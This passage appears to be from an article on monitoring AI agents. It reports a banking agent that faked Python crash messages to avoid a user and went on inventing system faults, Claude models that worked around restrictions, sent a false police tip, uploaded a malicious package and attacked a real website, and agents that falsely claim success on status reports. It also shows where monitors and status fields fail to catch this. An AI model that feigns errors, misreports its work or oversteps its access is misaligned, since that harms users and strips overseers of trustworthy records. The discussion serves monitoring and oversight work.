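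Huang and colleagues recommend that observers check more than whether a component is up, and that they send test requests resembling those applications make. Kubernetes partly supports this. Its documentation distinguishes liveness probes, which lead to a restart when they fail, from readiness probes, which test whether a program can accept requests. If a readiness probe fails, Kubernetes stops sending requests to the program but leaves it running. An operator could set the invoice agent's readiness probe to fail whenever the bank's interface is down, so that the agent receives no new invoices until the connection returns. But the probe checks only what the operator chose to test, and testing the connection would not detect a payment to the wrong account.

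### Errors that turn into plausible output

In a gray failure, the user knows that something is wrong, but this was not always true in the personal-assistant system that Wu runs and has studied. The system sends its owner digests and analyses through messaging apps, and in 4 of the 22 incidents it turned an internal problem into fluent, false content. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible".

One of them began with a malformed character in text collected from the web:

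1. The character interrupted the writing of a request to a language model, and the receiving program rejected the incomplete request with an error message.
2. A script printed the error message to the channel meant for results, so the system stored it as if it were news.
3. A language model searched the stored material for themes and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, and there was no such crisis.
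4. The system sent the analysis to its owner as part of a routine digest.

Every test stayed green. Redirecting the script's error messages to the proper channel was enough to break the chain.

Conventional code can also produce a fail-plausible failure. When the model call for a weekly review failed, a script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded in a status file that the model had done the work. The review looked plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks, and a monitor that read the status file would have found nothing wrong.

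In a different kind of incident, a heartbeat mechanism silenced the agent. The agent had saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, with no sign that the software reserved that name for its heartbeat protocol. Any text in the file activated an instruction to reply with a fixed acknowledgement if nothing needed attention, and another component removed these acknowledgements from outgoing messages. For 13 hours, the model answered every message, but the owner received none of the replies.

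The table gives five more failures from Wu's system, including some in its monitoring tools.

| What went wrong | How long it lasted | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| A monitoring job couldn't find its list of tasks, so it examined three disabled ones | 5 days | a stale warning in the job's own report, which led a person to trace the data |
| A monitoring script crashed and stayed down | 7 days | not stated |
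| Backups to an external drive failed | 60 days | the operating system's log, after six wrong explanations |
| Software tests wrote invented failures into the real monitoring records | about 2 months | an inspection of the records before a decision that depended on them |
| 67 automated checks ran no code and always passed | months | a deliberate fault that one check should have caught |

The backup failure lasted so long partly because the operating system also denied the diagnostic tools access. The tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal.

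Wu also reviewed whether the automated checks that existed at the time could have caught the first 15 incidents. Those checks could not have fully caught any of them, and would have given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring. This suggests that a check written after the invoice agent misread a column would probably catch another misread column, but not a new kind of mistake.

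### An automated reader with its own silent failures

A person reading the output had found most of the silent failures, so Wu (2026) tried to automate the reading. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* describes a daily program that applies five fixed rules to the system's output. One rule looks for error codes in text meant for the owner, and another looks for repeated filler. If a rule finds something, a language model examines the text and has to quote its evidence word for word. The program discards quotations that don't appear in the text, and drops the reported problem if no quotations remain.

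In tests of the fixed rules alone, the program caught all six examples of known patterns and flagged none of the four texts that were sound, but it missed all four examples of new patterns. One of those was a false report that a conference had accepted a paper, and it contained no error code or other telltale wording. Of 24 incidents in Wu's records, 16 had produced no text for the owner that such a program could examine, as happens when a backup fails.

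Wu set the rules for evaluating the program before looking at the results. The program raised no alarms in 12 observed days of full operation, so the share of its alarms that were correct was undefined, and Wu reported it that way instead of claiming 100%. This is weak evidence because even if detectable failures occurred on one day in five on average, there would still be about a 7% chance of 12 days without an alarm.

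The program also had ten silent failures. It once reported that a complete document had been cut off, because it had read only the first 2,000 characters. Its launcher never loaded the setting that was supposed to take it out of trial mode. It recorded the day's run as "ok" even if it failed to save its daily report. By Wu's account, people found all ten failures by reading the program's reports critically, auditing its code and checking its connections before relying on it, rather than through its ordinary operation.

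### Agents that pretended to have crashed

Even a crash can be hard to interpret. Crash detectors trigger when a system stops responding, but people also rely on error messages, which a language model can write.

Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, describe a banking agent that ran on GPT-4o and had to ask for a one-time password before giving out billing information. In an early, uncontrolled test, a user threatened that the connection to the model would "die" unless the agent gave the information. The agent replied with what looked like a Python error message, including a memory address, and produced two more when the user persisted, although no such errors had occurred anywhere in the system. When the user claimed to have a password, the agent resumed normal service.

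The three researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, never reproduced the full pretence, but they found milder versions in controlled tests where a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. They gradually removed the agent's honest ways of declining a request, such as admitting that it was an AI or citing a policy. The agent invented no faults in 360 turns while these remained available. It began inventing them once the researchers had removed the billing data and forbidden it to drop its role. In one case it blamed a slow hand-off to a "billing module" that its instructions never mentioned.

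The researchers then ran eight sessions of 60 turns each. The agent invented faults in six of them, starting between turns 11 and 32. Invented faults appeared in 14 of 240 turns at the milder of two settings and in 71 of 240 at the harsher one.

Supplying the correct data helped only if the agent had not yet invented a fault, in which case it used the data at once. After one invented fault, the agent acknowledged the data but kept claiming that there were system problems. After two or more, it ignored the data. This pattern comes from only six trials, each under different conditions.

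These experiments used one model, which is old by late 2026, and the instructions left it little or no honest option. At the harsher setting, the instructions also contained fragments of error messages and forbade the agent to retract anything. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that ordinary company rules, combined with a routine outage, could put a deployed agent in a similar position. They did not measure how often this happens.

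One feigned crash is enough to show that an error message in an agent's reply doesn't prove that an error occurred. Operators should rely on records that the model can't write, such as the operating system's note that a process ended. Rodríguez and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's claims with the record of its tool calls, but have not tested this. If the invoice agent blames a timeout at the bank but the record contains the bank's reply, the claim is false.

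Without such a record, faking a crash could also protect an agent from blame. A signed payment to the wrong account can prove misbehaviour, but a missing answer is usually grounds only for suspicion. If the invoice agent replied to an auditor's questions with error messages, the auditor might assume a technical problem and try again later.

### Slow detection and fast shutdown

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, which was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic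 considered the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Stopping a model can be quick once somebody has noticed a problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A faster halt would have made almost no difference in the Philadelphia case, because the fault went unnoticed for two months and nobody had a reason to order a halt.

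Other incidents at Anthropic involved attacks on real computer systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described it as a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

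The false description may not fully explain these attacks. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic also found that the models had kept to their assigned exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never tried to conceal evidence. Liveness checks don't examine the record of what a model did, so an honest record helps only if someone reviews it separately.

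Anthropic has since tried to detect misbehaviour sooner. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This could reduce the delay from months to moments for behaviour it recognises. A false tip sent over a permitted internet connection might not fit either description.

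### Who fills in each status field

Some engineers want agents to publish more detailed status information than a ping provides, but these reports may not be trustworthy. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that conventional services report their status faithfully, whereas capable agents under pressure may falsely claim success or hide evidence of failure.

The Agent Status Protocol of Gosmar and colleagues describes an agent along five dimensions: its lifecycle, health, tasks, turn in a conversation, and any restrictions a guardrail or operator has imposed. A status server collects the reports. *Agent Health State* (Liang, 2026) proposes a simpler arrangement in which each agent publishes its condition at a standard web address. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document for internet standards, and expires on 7 December 2026 unless a new version replaces it.

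| Field | Proposal | Who supplies it | What others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, busy or at capacity | Status Protocol | the agent | very little, since only the agent knows its capacity |
| Healthy, or a required tool is down | Status Protocol | the agent | other agents can contradict it, and the server shows both reports |
| Task completed | Status Protocol | the agent | the protocol prescribes no check of the result |
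| Stalled | Status Protocol | the server | the server relies on a progress counter that the agent supplies |
| Unreachable | Status Protocol | the server | the server itself observes that messages have stopped |
| Crashed | Status Protocol | a supervisor or adapter | the supervisor runs the process and can see it end |
| Quarantined | Status Protocol | usually a guardrail or operator | the agent cannot remove the label |
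| Share of requests answered without error | Health State | the agent's own web address | users can compare it with their own requests |
| Days since the model changed | Health State | the agent's own web address | the draft prescribes no check |

The Status Protocol's best-supported fields cover silence and crashes, which ordinary liveness checks already detect. An agent that faked a crash in a chat window would not change the "crashed" field, because a supervisor or adapter supplies it. But the banking agent could have reported that a required tool was down, a claim much like the excuses it invented. The server would have shown that report as the agent's condition, alongside any conflicting reports from other agents.

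The "stalled" status catches an agent whose heartbeats continue after its work has stopped, which can happen when a separate thread sends them. The agent must increase its progress counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call or a tool call. If the agent has an active task and the counter doesn't rise for a set time, the server marks the agent as stalled. Like a heartbeat from the work loop, the counter can't be used to tell a payment to the wrong account from a correct one.

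The protocol also bars prompts, outputs and user data from status messages. This protects privacy, but it prevents the server from comparing account numbers. A guardrail that can read the payment orders has to compare the numbers and report any violation. Guardrails send heartbeats too, so an operator would learn if one stopped. But a guardrail that kept running and missed every wrong account would still look healthy, as Wu's automated reader did during several of its failures.

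Liang's draft calls an agent "healthy" if at least 95% of requests in the measurement period received a reply without an error. If the invoice agent handled 40 invoices without an error message and paid the wrong account every time, it would score 100%. Liang warns that a compromised agent could falsely report that it is healthy, and tells users not to treat that status as proof that the agent is trustworthy.

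Liang's own figures suggest that simple checks remain useful. Of 181,666 AI agents with public web addresses, only 2,201, or 1.2%, gave a valid response during 30 days of monitoring. Some of the others may just have had outdated addresses in a directory, and the figures leave out agents on private networks. Even so, a ping is a sensible first check for anyone choosing an agent from such a directory.

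### What case reports leave out

Reports of individual incidents rarely include the number of tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 recorded runs from seven agent frameworks, a rate of 16.5%. Those runs came from two collections of security-related tasks, so the rate for an agent doing other work, such as processing invoices, could be much higher or lower.

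Axios reports that one of Anthropic's searches covered more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The Next Web reports that another covered 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet. Four in 481 million is not a useful failure rate, because one of the models attacked a website in four runs, and most of the transcripts may have given a model no opportunity to do anything similar. The search could also have missed kinds of incidents nobody had thought to look for.

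Published detection times are probably too short on average, because they exclude faults that no one has found yet. Wu's system had been in production for only about three months when the study of 22 incidents ended, so the study could not have recorded a fault that stayed hidden for a year. The owner may also have been unusually attentive, as Wu acknowledges. A company whose staff seldom read an agent's output might take longer to notice the same faults.

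An operator can plant errors to estimate roughly how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose that reviewers find 15 of 20 planted errors in the invoice agent's payments, and also find 30 real ones. If real errors were as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers would have found about three quarters of them, leaving about ten of 40 undiscovered. Planted errors are often easier to recognise than real ones, so the true total is probably higher.
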